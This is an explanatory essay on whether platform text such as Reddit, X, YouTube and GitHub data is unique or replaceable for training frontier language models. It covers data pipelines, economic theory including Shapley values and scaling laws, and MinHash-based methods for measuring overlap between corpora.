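# Is Platform Data Unique or Substitutable for Training Frontier Language Models?

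## What training data is and what would make it unique

Large language models learn from text, most of which people wrote for other purposes, and much of it is on a few online services. Reddit has forum threads, X has short posts, YouTube has videos and their transcripts, and GitHub has computer code. Platform text is what users write or record on such services. Economists, regulators and investors disagree about whether it gives its owners a lasting advantage in building frontier models, the most capable models of their day, or whether developers without it can build equally capable models with other data.

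Large sums depend on whether other data can replace a platform's data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) maps 78 deals for AI training data, and the biggest deals run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Reddit, which licenses its archive to Google and OpenAI, announced in October 2026 that it would move most browsing behind a log-in. One reason, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026), was to protect what its chief executive, Steve Huffman, called an "extremely valuable corpus of data". If nobody can build a frontier model without Reddit, then Reddit can charge every developer a large share of what such a model is worth, and a start-up that cannot pay cannot build one. If other text works as well, the licence is worth roughly what that text would cost, plus whatever the buyer will pay to avoid a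 lawsuit.

Whether competitors need a dataset also matters for policy. Data is non-rival, meaning one developer's use of it leaves just as much for others. So when an owner withholds a dataset that competitors need, society loses a benefit that sharing could have provided cheaply. But ordering an owner to share a dataset that no competitor needs would not help competition and might reduce users' privacy.

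### How a language model gets its data

Most developers keep their data recipes secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, publishes its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each stage.

The first step is crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves copies of what it finds. Few developers need to start from nothing, because Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has been building a free public archive of web pages since 2008. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 and several other well-known models trained on filtered versions of this archive. The Olmo team used 104 of Common Crawl's crawls, up to the end of 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents.

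Text extraction then strips out the page's code and keeps the words. Filtering discards spam, adult sites, documents that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols, and (for Olmo) anything not in English. This filtering removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

The next step is deduplication, the removal of copies. Crawlers visit the same site many times, and sites copy one another. Exact copies made up 67% of what the Olmo team had left. A second pass removed near-copies, such as one article under two different headers, and a third cut repeated boilerplate from within documents. About 9.7 billion documents remained, under 4% of the original collection. Heavy duplication is normal for web data. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a project to build an English corpus from the same archive, exact deduplication alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Olmo's procedure keeps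 one document from each cluster of near-copies, so a forum post that somebody pasted into a blog can stay in the corpus even if the forum itself is missing.

The remaining text is still very uneven. Two small classifiers gave each document one of 24 topic labels and a quality score. The quality classifier's examples of good text came partly from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum, so Reddit had some influence on which pages scored well, including pages unrelated to Reddit.

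To choose the mix, the team then trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of sources and topics, fitted a statistical model to their results, and used the blend it predicted would perform best. That blend was weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the team repeated the best pages up to seven times and left out the worst. The finished mix held 5.93 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word. Web pages supplied 76% of the mix, academic PDFs 14% and code from GitHub 7%. Commercial developers use much the same steps to build larger datasets. For instance, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, including web data that was extracted from Common Crawl, filtered and deduplicated.

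Pretraining on such a mix, in which the model learns to predict the next token, is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Later stages use smaller, more specialised sets. Olmo 3's next stage, called "midtraining", used 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question-and-answer pairs. More than half of this was synthetic, meaning that a model had written or rewritten it, and 5.9 billion tokens came from Reddit To Flashcards, a set of questions and answers made from Reddit material. A short stage on long documents came next, followed by post-training, where the model learns from sample answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from problems whose solutions a computer can check. Platform text can enter at any of these stages. A source too small to have a noticeable effect among six trillion tokens may matter a good deal among 100 billion, so the Olmo team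 holds small but valuable sources back for midtraining.

Developers use benchmarks and ablations to find out whether a source helps. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models, such as GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. An ablation is an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without one part of the data and compares their scores. The Olmo team runs a version that uses less compute. It continues training a partly trained model on five billion tokens of the candidate data plus five billion tokens of web text, then compares the result with the same model after ten billion tokens of web text alone.

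### Four classes of platform data

How much a platform can withhold depends on how rivals might reach the data, and on this measure it falls into four classes.

*Openly crawlable text* is text that any crawler can fetch, such as public code on GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells its own AI products, yet Olmo 3's training mix includes 409 billion tokens of GitHub code, many of them repeats.

*Visible but barred text* is text that a person can read in a browser but that terms of service, a log-in or technical blocks put off limits to AI developers. New Reddit posts are an example. In October 2025 Reddit sued several data-scraping companies and Perplexity, an AI search firm. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) condemned the suit as a threat to the open web. Reddit's plan to require a log-in goes further. According to Oberoi, 59% of Reddit's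 130.3 million daily visitors in the third quarter of 2026 were logged out. Huffman wants to keep the front page open, however, and to let visitors from search engines and shared links see the page they came for. The company will first run tests in markets outside the United States to decide what to restrict.

A single site can fall into both of these classes. Older Reddit text still circulates in open research corpora. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, draws on Dolma, the Allen Institute's earlier public collection, and Reddit text makes up 11.9% of its training mix. The text Reddit can still keep from a determined rival is mostly what its users have written since those copies appeared.

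*Private messages and files* include emails, direct messages and company records. Crawlers cannot see them, but somebody may sell them. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX, which now makes the chatbot Grok, has discussed buying the customer records of failed start-ups as training material. Constantin adds that in Europe a failed company cannot sell data it never had a right to. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate that models have trained on less than 0.01% of the world's data, and that most of the rest is in private databases and behind log-ins. However, that figure measures volume, which is a poor guide to how much a model would learn.

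*Usage records* are logs of what people do with a product, such as the queries they type into Google Search and the results they click, the chats they have with an assistant, and the code suggestions they accept. Unlike the other classes of data, usage records are not written for a reader, and they keep accumulating for as long as people use the product. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, a working paper on competition in AI, notes that rivals often have no access to this data because it is generated inside a closed system.

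Google has the widest range of holdings. It owns Search and YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. Radsch reports that Google trains its own models on YouTube material and has told other companies that doing so would break YouTube's terms. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and has trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts; Europeans got a way to opt out after complaints and lawsuits. Microsoft has GitHub, LinkedIn and the search engine Bing, along with usage records from GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Unlike these companies, Reddit sells access to its archive and does not compete at the frontier itself, but advertising still brought in 94% of its revenue in the quarter that Birchall (2026) cites in *Reddit COO targets 1 billion users*.

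The owner of X's posts also makes Grok, and X restricts what other developers may do with those posts. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired X and then merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026. In July xAI took the name SpaceXAI, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI* (Hutchinson, 2026) confirms that the combined company includes X. By October the company's *Terms of Service* (2026) used the name SpaceXSI, although the legal entity is still SpaceXAI LLC.

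### Marginal value

A developer buying a dataset wants to know its marginal value, which is how much adding it to the developer's existing data improves the model. A dataset is *substitutable* if its marginal value is small because other obtainable data provides the same improvement. It is *unique* if its marginal value is large and stays large whatever other data the developer could obtain. A forum thread is not unique in this sense just because nobody else wrote exactly those words.

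Suppose that a model trained only on a forum's archive answers 50 out of 100 test questions correctly, a model trained only on the open web answers 70, and a model trained on both answers 71. The archive contains a lot of useful information, but it adds only one correct answer for a developer who already has the open web. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this context-dependence, meaning that a dataset's value varies with what the buyer already holds, what the buyer wants to do, and what other data it will be combined with.

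Whether a dataset is substitutable depends as much on the buyer's purpose as on the data the buyer already has. One extra correct answer per hundred test questions could be noise, or it could reflect a large gain in a narrow subject that the test barely covers, such as current slang or complaints about a particular dishwasher. So a dataset may be substitutable for general ability and unique for one task. Substitutability also depends on how much text the developer can use. The Olmo team had a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens and trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion, so adding text to the mix meant leaving other text out. A developer in that position has to compare new text with the text it would displace.

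### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about uniqueness tend to conflate three questions: whether the text exists anywhere else, whether a model trained without it performs worse, and whether a rival can buy or make something that closes the gap. Answering the first requires comparing corpora, and answering the second requires an ablation or something close to it. The answer to the third depends on prices, the law and what a developer can produce for itself.

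A text can have no copies and greatly improve a model's performance, yet a competitor can still do without it, as happened in the making of Olmo 3. SwallowMath is a published set of mathematical web pages rewritten by Llama, Meta's family of models, and its wording existed nowhere else. Ettinger and colleagues found that 3.6 billion tokens of it raised a model's score by 16.0 points on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and by 24.5 points on GSM8K. But the set carried licence restrictions because Llama had produced it. So the team gave the same kind of source pages and the same instructions to a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3, and the resulting replacement raised the two scores by 18.5 and 27.4 points.

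This case was easy because the underlying pages were open to everyone. A developer with no access to recent Reddit threads cannot rewrite them. It could pay people to write similar threads, and labs already spend heavily on commissioned work from experts, or it could have a model invent the conversations. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think synthetic data can partly replace real data but is weaker on unusual cases and new subjects. They add that nobody has yet measured how much real data it can replace.

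### The two positions

Those who believe that data confers lasting power usually base their case on more than a single archive. Radsch describes a dominant firm as having stores of data, control over who else may use them, and products that generate more data every day, all of which strengthen one another. A rival might find a replacement for YouTube transcripts and still have nothing comparable to Google's search logs. The platforms themselves make a narrower argument, that records of people talking to people become harder to find as machine-written text fills the web. Huffman has called Reddit "the antidote to an automated web", according to PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026). He has also said that people "don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit", as quoted in eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*.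 That may well be right, but it is a claim about readers, and it could be true even if Reddit's text added nothing to a model's training.

The opposing view is that most of this data can be replaced. According to Radsch, who disputes their 2025 argument, Abbott and Marar hold that much proprietary data is neither unique nor irreplaceable, and that user feedback is therefore unlikely to give any firm control of the AI market. Free corpora support their case, because a seller cannot charge much more for text than the value it adds to what Common Crawl already provides for free. Models like Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers publish all of its training data, also support it. Olmo scores 96.2 on MATH, against 95.4 for Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size trained on about six times as many tokens, but it trails Qwen by ten points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Both models are far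 smaller than frontier models. Olmo's open training data also includes data from platforms, such as the GitHub code and the Reddit flashcards.

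## Economic theory: when a dataset gives its owner an advantage

In 1991, the business strategy scholar Jay Barney proposed that a resource can protect a company from competitors for long only if it passes four tests: it must be valuable, rare, hard to imitate and without substitutes. Lambrecht and Tucker (2017), in *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?*, applied these tests to the data that companies collect about their customers and concluded that it usually fails at least one and often several. Tucker (2020), in *Digital Data as an Essential Facility*, used the framework again when discussing whether data is so necessary to competitors that the law should make its owner share it.

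The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, funded the 2017 article. The article is about customer records and predates commercial language models, so some of its arguments apply less well to platform text.

### The four tests

Lambrecht and Tucker doubted that customer data is worth much by itself. Companies had trouble combining records from different systems, analysing loosely organised material such as text and video, and telling causes from correlations. For instance, a shoe shop might advertise to people who have visited its website and find that they buy more shoes than average. But these people were already interested in the shop, so it cannot tell from the records whether the advertisement worked. To find out, the shop has to run an experiment that withholds the advertisement from some visitors chosen at random.

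Most of this does not apply to language models. They learn from loosely organised text, and a model can learn to predict the next token without anyone working out what caused people to buy a product. So platform text passes the test of value fairly easily. But Lambrecht and Tucker's broader point, that data is worth little without people who know how to use it, still holds. A developer that could not filter and blend text, or run ablations, would get little out of Reddit's archive.

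On rarity, they pointed out that people use many online services and leave similar traces on each. This is partly true of text. Somebody who complains about a dishwasher on Reddit may also review it on a shop's website. Many model developers already have public GitHub code and older Reddit threads. Private messages and Google's search logs are much rarer.

Customer data is also easy to imitate, according to Lambrecht and Tucker, because copying it costs almost nothing and an industry has grown up to resell it. In their example, Target, an American retail chain, reportedly used purchase records to predict which customers were pregnant. A competitor without those records could buy data on expectant parents from Experian, a credit-scoring agency. Platform text is just as cheap to copy, but often no other company sells an equivalent. In practice, only Reddit can sell new Reddit threads in bulk,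 and it can refuse. A competitor could start its own forum, but it would have to persuade people to leave the one that other users are already on.

To show that data has substitutes, Lambrecht and Tucker list start-ups that beat companies with far more of it. WhatsApp had only 55 employees when Facebook bought it for $22 billion. Facebook itself had overtaken Myspace, which had overtaken Friendster. Airbnb, Uber and the dating app Tinder also started without much data. But the list includes only successes, and leaves out start-ups that may have failed for lack of data. Two of the successes also had help from Facebook that it could have refused to give. Tinder let people sign up through Facebook, and the game Candy Crush Saga showed players how far their Facebook friends had got.

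These cases have a further problem as evidence about language models. WhatsApp won users with a cheap, simple product and did not have to reproduce anything the phone companies could do with their data. Similarly, an AI developer might win customers with a better app despite having a weaker model, but that would not show that the model didn't need the missing text.

### What a dataset adds to the rest

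The test of substitutes can be made more exact with a formula for marginal value. Let S be all the data a developer already has, and V(S) the performance of a model trained on it. The marginal value of another dataset, i, is

V(S with i) − V(S)

Suppose a model needs to learn 100 facts. The open web covers 80 of them. Platform A covers 50, of which 45 are also on the web. Platform B covers only four of the five facts that A has and the web lacks. The same archive from A would add 50 facts for a developer with no data, five for a developer that already has the web, and one for a developer that has both the web and B.

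This limits what A's owner can charge. A developer that has the web can buy B instead and miss only one fact, so it will pay no more for A than the price of B plus the value of that fact. But if B's owner refuses to sell, perhaps because it trains its own models, A is the only source of all five facts and its owner can charge more. Whether a dataset is unique therefore depends partly on whether the owners of similar data will sell.

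Overlap is likely to be greatest for popular subjects. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) estimates how much access to a book's pirated text helped commercial models fill in names blanked out of that text. Access helped more with obscure books than with popular ones, probably because people summarise and quote popular books widely online. Jia and Nagaraj think owners of unusual material should therefore have more bargaining power.

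Dai, Farboodi and colleagues are less optimistic about the owners of such material in *Market Design for AI* (2026). In their mathematical model, the works of different creators overlap, so anyone who sells a work is also selling part of other people's. An AI company with few competitors can use this to hold down the price of all the works. The company also prefers representative material, so the most original creators are underpaid the most, compared with what would be best for society. They call this the "originality penalty". How much the penalty affects platforms depends on how many developers are bidding. Reddit, which has at least two large buyers, is in a much better position than a lone blogger.

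Datasets can also make each other more useful. The formula allows for this, but the example with 100 facts leaves it out because it only counts facts. A set of exam questions and a set of worked answers might each teach a model little alone but a lot together. In that case, the marginal value of the answers rises when the developer gets the questions.

### Dividing the credit between similar datasets

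Ablations can be misleading when two datasets are similar. Suppose that platforms C and D both hold the same ten facts, which appear nowhere else. Leaving out either platform does no harm, because the other still supplies the facts. Each has a marginal value of zero, yet a developer that loses both loses all ten facts. So an ablation that removes a single forum cannot show that a developer could do without forums altogether.

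The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this problem. A dataset's Shapley value is the average amount that it adds to the datasets before it, taken over every possible order of the datasets. C adds ten facts if it comes before D and none if it comes after, so its Shapley value is five. D's is also five, and the two values add up to the ten facts that C and D provide together.

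Here are the results for the open web and platforms A and B, which cover 85 facts between them:

| Dataset | Facts covered | Facts lost if only this dataset is missing | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open web | 80 | 35 | 57.5 |
| Platform A | 50 | 1 | 25.5 |
| Platform B | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Each dataset gets full credit for a fact that no other dataset contains and half credit for a fact that it shares with one other dataset. A gets 22.5 for the facts it shares with the web, 2 for the facts it shares with B, and 1 for the fact that only A contains.

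A's Shapley value of 25.5 facts overstates what its archive is worth to a developer deciding whether to buy it. The figure includes orderings in which A arrives before the open web, but every developer can get much of the web from Common Crawl for free. If the developer already has the web, A's Shapley value drops to three and B's stays at two. If the developer already has B as well, A is worth one fact, as before. Shapley values are more useful for dividing money fairly than for deciding what to buy. They also take a lot of computation, because an exact answer requires a trained model for every combination of datasets. Three datasets have eight combinations, counting the one with no data, and 20 datasets have more than a million.

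Dai and colleagues suggest a similar way to pay creators. An intermediary would negotiate with the AI company for all creators and divide the money using weights based on a measure related to the Shapley value. This would help creators resist a powerful buyer, but collective selling also removes competition between substitutes. If C and D compete, they can undercut each other until the price is close to zero, since another copy costs them almost nothing. If one agent sells for both, or if C buys D, the seller can charge for all ten facts. A group of datasets can therefore give its owner market power even if each dataset is easy to replace.

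### Diminishing returns to quantity

More text tends to help less and less, even when it does not repeat old text. Lambrecht and Tucker made this point about customer data, noting that Google typically used random samples of 0.1% of the available data for its analyses. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) cites a study of sales forecasts at Amazon. A product's forecasts improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, so halving the error would take about four times as many weeks. Data on more products in the same category hardly helped.

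For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers usually call it the Chinchilla paper, after the model that it introduced. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

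L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss from the part of language that no model could predict. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Jia and Nagaraj. The data term is 0.0840 when D is 15 trillion and 0.0825 when D is 16 trillion, so another trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.0015. Going from one trillion tokens to two would have lowered it by 0.0316, about 21 times as much. For scale, a trillion tokens is more than twice the amount of GitHub code in Olmo 3's training mix, counting repeats.

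A developer could also make up for the missing trillion tokens with a bigger model. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) describes model size and training data as broad substitutes, citing the Chinchilla work. According to the formula, making the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, about 10% bigger would lower the loss by the same 0.0015. The developer would have to pay for the extra computing power, but no platform could refuse to supply it.

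These numbers are only a rough guide. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly used between five and 500 billion tokens per model, so applying their formula to 15 trillion extrapolates far beyond that range. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants from the original paper's published charts and got quite different values, with a coefficient of 2,085 instead of 410.7 and an exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. With their constants, going from 15 to 16 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.0007, half as much as with the original constants, which strengthens the case for diminishing returns.

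A more serious limitation is that the formula counts tokens regardless of their content. It estimates the effect of adding more text of the same kind, whereas platforms say that theirs is different. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) adds a measure of data quality to the formula, so that better text can make up for having less of it. If each platform token helped as much as three ordinary ones, one trillion of them would lower the loss by about 0.0042 under the original constants, a bigger gain but still a small one.

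The average loss, like a benchmark score, can also hide a large improvement in one subject. Suppose one token in a thousand is about repairing dishwashers, and a new dataset lowers the loss on those tokens by 1.5 without changing anything else. The average loss falls by only 0.0015, but on dishwasher repair the model now typically gives the correct next token about four and a half times the probability it did before. Diminishing returns are therefore good evidence that no platform is essential for general ability, but much weaker evidence about specialised knowledge.

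### Selling to many buyers or to one

Because data is non-rival, an owner can license the same archive to every developer. Jones and Tonetti point out that non-rivalry also rules out an ordinary competitive market, because anyone who could buy and resell data at fixed prices would buy one copy and resell it endlessly. An owner therefore needs contracts or technical barriers to stop buyers from passing its data on.

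The owner can also sell the data exclusively to one buyer. Whether this earns more than selling to several depends on how much the buyer gains from being the only one to have it. Suppose four developers would each pay $30 million for shared access to an archive, or $120 million in total. If one of them would pay $80 million for exclusive use, the owner earns more by selling to all four. But that developer might pay $200 million if exclusive use would let it take customers from the other three, and the owner would then earn more by selling only to that developer.

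An exclusive licence to an archive is not worth much if the archive has good substitutes, since other developers can use those instead. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most licences for AI training data are non-exclusive and that buyers pay extra for exclusivity. We would expect this if most datasets were replaceable, but it is weak evidence, because four developers buying non-exclusive licences can together pay more than one would pay for an exclusive licence, even when the archive has no substitute.

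Buyers also struggle to know what an archive is worth to them. They could find out by training a model with it, but a developer that has the archive long enough to do that could keep a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the "verification paradox". Because of it, the price of a licence may reflect a buyer's guess about marginal value more than any measurement.

An owner that builds its own models has another reason not to sell its data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies produce data whenever people use their products. Their main example is self-driving cars, where each mile driven helps improve future trips. A company can earn money by selling this data, but the more it sells, the more likely a competitor is to replace the company. Companies therefore use all their own data and may sell very little, even though society would gain if others could use it too. In a shorter article,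 *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti add that exclusive rights to data hold back the competition that drives innovation. They would give the rights to consumers, who have no reason to favour one company and would sell to many.

Google's position with YouTube resembles this, as does SpaceX's with posts on X. The owner will license its data only if the fee exceeds the profit it expects to lose to a stronger competitor. But a refusal to sell does not prove that the data is unique. If an archive adds little to a competitor's model, the competitor will offer little for it, and the owner loses little by refusing. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot show whether the data is unique either, because it assumes that a company without data can produce nothing.

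### Why a small advantage could still matter

The theory so far mostly supports the view that platform data is replaceable. Those who disagree can reply that substitutes are running out. Once every developer has trained on the open web, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, and new text must come from elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how much is left, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that AI companies are already turning to private sources.

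In the example with 100 facts, A's archive added only one fact for a developer that had the web and B. If B stops selling, A's archive adds five facts for a developer that does not already have B's data. If the websites that cover 20 of the facts A shares with the web also shut out AI developers, it adds 25 for a newcomer. A can then charge much more without having added anything to its archive. The effect is weaker for facts already in circulation, because developers keep the copies they have made and Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, and strongest for whatever people write after the websites close.

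A small improvement may also be worth a lot of money when competitors' models are about equally good. Suppose two developers each have a model that contains 84 facts, and customers can easily switch to whichever model is better. If one developer gets an 85th fact from A, it could take most of the market. The extra fact would then be worth far more than an 85th of the model's earnings.

This is a good argument for why a developer might pay a high price for a dataset that adds little, but it is less convincing as an argument that the dataset is unique. The other developer can look for its own 85th fact, or catch up with better filtering, more computing power or text commissioned from experts. All of these become more valuable when the race is close. A platform can decide the outcome only if it provides something that customers care about and competitors cannot get any other way.

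Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj make a different argument, which does not require any single dataset to be irreplaceable. They build on the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that the profits from an invention often go to whoever controls the other things needed to sell it, which he called *complementary assets*. They list six for AI: the hardware and software for training, the ability to run models for large numbers of users, safety procedures, benchmarks, large amounts of non-public training data, and "data network effects", in which people's use of a model produces information that improves it and so attracts more users. A new company might be able to replace any one of these assets but not all six at once. Azoulay and colleagues expect a few large companies to dominate the development of general-purpose models, and most start-ups to build applications on top of those models.

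They think it is probably too early to say that user feedback will favour the companies with the most of it. They also note that existing assets could become less important because of cheaper ways to adapt models and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. An OECD policy brief describes the market for general-purpose models as dynamic over the past three years, but warns of structural risks elsewhere in the industry.

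Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, also see a tendency towards concentration, because AI companies benefit from economies of scale. For example, an archive licence priced at $50 million a year costs a developer with a billion users five cents per user, but costs one with a million users $50 per user. Azoulay and colleagues point out that if courts decide developers need licences for most of their training text, only companies with plenty of money or legal expertise may be able to put together a large enough collection. This could happen even if every archive had a substitute, because the substitutes would need licences too.

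Competition specialists disagree about how justified such worries are. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) cites Hagiu and Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025) for the view that AI markets are highly prone to monopoly, but rejects that view as overstated.

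## Measuring overlap between training corpora

In the example with 100 facts, the overlap between datasets was given. Researchers have to measure the overlap between real corpora, and the result depends on what they count as "the same".

Two corpora can overlap in three ways: they can contain pages from the same URLs, the same or nearly the same text regardless of where it came from, or the same information in different words. Shared information matters most for whether one archive can replace another, but it is the hardest to measure, so most published figures are about URLs and text. URL overlap and text overlap can differ a lot, because a news site's front page keeps its URL while its text changes every hour, and one news agency report can appear word for word at dozens of URLs.

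### Hashing and MinHash

Comparing every document with every other is impractical, since a billion documents make about 500 quadrillion pairs. *Exact hashing* avoids these comparisons by using a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and changing even a comma almost certainly gives a different one. So a computer can calculate one number per document, sort the numbers and look for repeats.

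Exact matching misses texts that are only nearly the same. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) looked for such near-copies in C4, an English corpus. Google researchers had removed repeated paragraphs when they made C4 from Common Crawl, but 3% of its documents still had near-copies. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figure was 14%, partly because news sites often carry the same article.

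The usual tool for finding near-copies is *MinHash*, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder described in 1997. It starts by cutting each document into short overlapping runs of words or characters. Take these two sentences:

- my dishwasher leaks water from the door
- our dishwasher leaks water from the door

Each contains five runs of three words. Four of them, such as "leaks water from", appear in both sentences. Each sentence also has one run of its own, so there are six different runs altogether. The *Jaccard similarity* is the number of shared runs divided by the number that appear in either text:

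J = 4 / 6 ≈ 0.67

MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity without comparing the full lists. It hashes every run in a document and keeps only the smallest number. Hash functions scatter their results as if at random, so each of the six distinct runs in the two sentences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The sentences' smallest numbers match only if one of the four shared runs has it, so the chance of a match is 4/6, which is exactly the Jaccard similarity. The share of matches across a hundred or so different hash functions gives a good estimate.

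There are still too many pairs to check, so the method sorts the numbers into bands and compares only documents that agree on a whole band. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, use 112 numbers in 14 bands of eight. The chance that two documents with similarity s agree on at least one band is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

This is 92% when s is 0.8, 43% when it is 0.67 and 5% when it is 0.5. Alrashed and Orabona then count a pair as near-copies if the estimated similarity is above 0.8. With runs of three words, the dishwasher sentences would fail this test. But Alrashed and Orabona use runs of five characters. The sentences share 33 of their 38 different runs, a similarity of 0.87, so they would pass. A small change matters much less in longer texts. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word article leaves a similarity of 0.98, even with runs of five words.

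MinHash compares whole documents, so it would miss a 100-word forum post quoted inside a 1,000-word article. To catch such cases, Lee and colleagues also searched for identical passages of at least 50 tokens, and found that these made up 7% of C4's tokens. MinHash can also wrongly match pages that contain different facts. For instance, Lee and colleagues found two flight advertisements in C4 with nearly the same wording, one for Halifax to Basel and the other for Maui to Dubrovnik. The dates and numbers of flights also differed.

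Neither method can detect a paraphrase. "Water is coming out of the front of my dishwasher" describes much the same problem as the two sentences above, but shares no run of three words with either. In Nemotron-CC, another corpus based on Common Crawl, a model produced 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens by rephrasing web text. Researchers normally search a corpus for copies of the benchmark questions they plan to use. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports skipping this check for Nemotron-CC because matching runs of words cannot find rephrased text. For the same reason, a comparison between Nemotron-CC and its original web pages would miss much of what they share.

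### The same source can produce different text

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used exact matching to compare ten corpora that developers were using at the time. Three of them, C4, OSCAR and mC4-en (the English part of a multilingual version of C4), come from Common Crawl. These three had 6,767,877 URLs in common, equal to about 2% of C4's documents. But only 12,854 texts were identical in all three, or about one for every 500 shared URLs.

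C4's documents made up only 0.04% of mC4-en. Because mC4-en draws on a larger set of crawls that includes C4's, C4 would have made up about 9% of it if all its documents had survived intact. Elazar and colleagues suspect that formatting differences explain the low overlap, but they did not test this.

Exact matching can miss documents that two corpora share in slightly different forms. C4's filter deletes lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, and one missing line is enough to change a document's hash. A page may also have changed between two crawls. S2ORC and peS2o, two collections of academic papers in the same study, share no identical documents even though peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC. They format the sections of each paper differently, so none of the documents match exactly.

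In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of text extraction by running three popular extraction programs on the same Common Crawl pages, then filtering and deduplicating each program's output in the same way. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, 61% survived with only one. Filtering depended on the extracted text, so the same page could pass with one program and fail with another.

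Despite this, the three corpora produced similar models. Seven-billion-parameter models trained on them scored 42.6, 41.9 and 41.2 on a set of standard language tasks, and differences that small may be noise. So corpora can contain mostly different pages and still be good substitutes for general training.

Results on tables were very different, because one of the extraction programs, jusText, usually deletes them. Li and colleagues trained models on data in which a fifth was pages with tables, then tested them with questions about tables. The model scored 11.9 when the best program had extracted those pages and 1.6 when jusText had. So even if two developers have the same page, one may lack the useful part of it.

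### Near-copies in larger collections

Alrashed and Orabona looked for near-copies in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi corpora from several research groups. Removing them shrank the combined collections by 41% to 45%. The Turkish parts of FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 had the largest overlap of any pair, at 9.19 billion tokens, followed by the Arabic parts of C4 and CulturaX, at 9.16 billion. The pairwise figures seem to include only text found in exactly two corpora, because for each language they add up to roughly the total for such text. Another 25 billion Arabic tokens appeared in three or more corpora.

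Alrashed and Orabona treat each corpus as an independent judgment of whether a text is worth keeping. However, CulturaX is a merger of mC4 and OSCAR, so its large overlap with C4 is weak evidence that two groups independently chose to keep the same texts.

After deduplication, between 30% and 36% of the remaining tokens came from texts that had appeared in at least two corpora. About two thirds came from texts that had appeared in only one, even though most of the corpora draw on Common Crawl. Low overlap therefore does not show that two corpora have independent sources, since their makers may have used different crawls of the same sites or kept different pages.

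Collections of PDFs differ from web crawls. FinePDFs had about 680,000 Arabic documents, and only 5,551 of its texts also appeared in another corpus. In ArabicWeb24, a collection of web pages, about 10.3 million texts, more than a quarter, also appeared elsewhere. Although 94% of ArabicWeb24's documents survived deduplication, that figure understates the overlap because the procedure keeps the first copy it processes.

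The pattern is similar in German. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) built a corpus from 26 crawls of German universities' websites and compared its German documents with three large open datasets. MinHash found no possible near-copy for 88% of the documents. Web pages hardly ever matched PDFs. Among web pages, 11% had a possible near-copy in FineWeb2, but only 6% had an address that also appeared there, since the same text often appears at several addresses.

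Others could also get the other 88%, because the pages were on public websites and broad crawls had missed or discarded them. Idahl and colleagues collected 87.6 billion German tokens of academic research by going to these sites directly. The German parts of FineWeb2 and FinePDFs together contain 64.9 billion such tokens, although they are almost five times as large overall. A text with no copies in any open corpus may still be easy to obtain, unless its owner can block crawlers.

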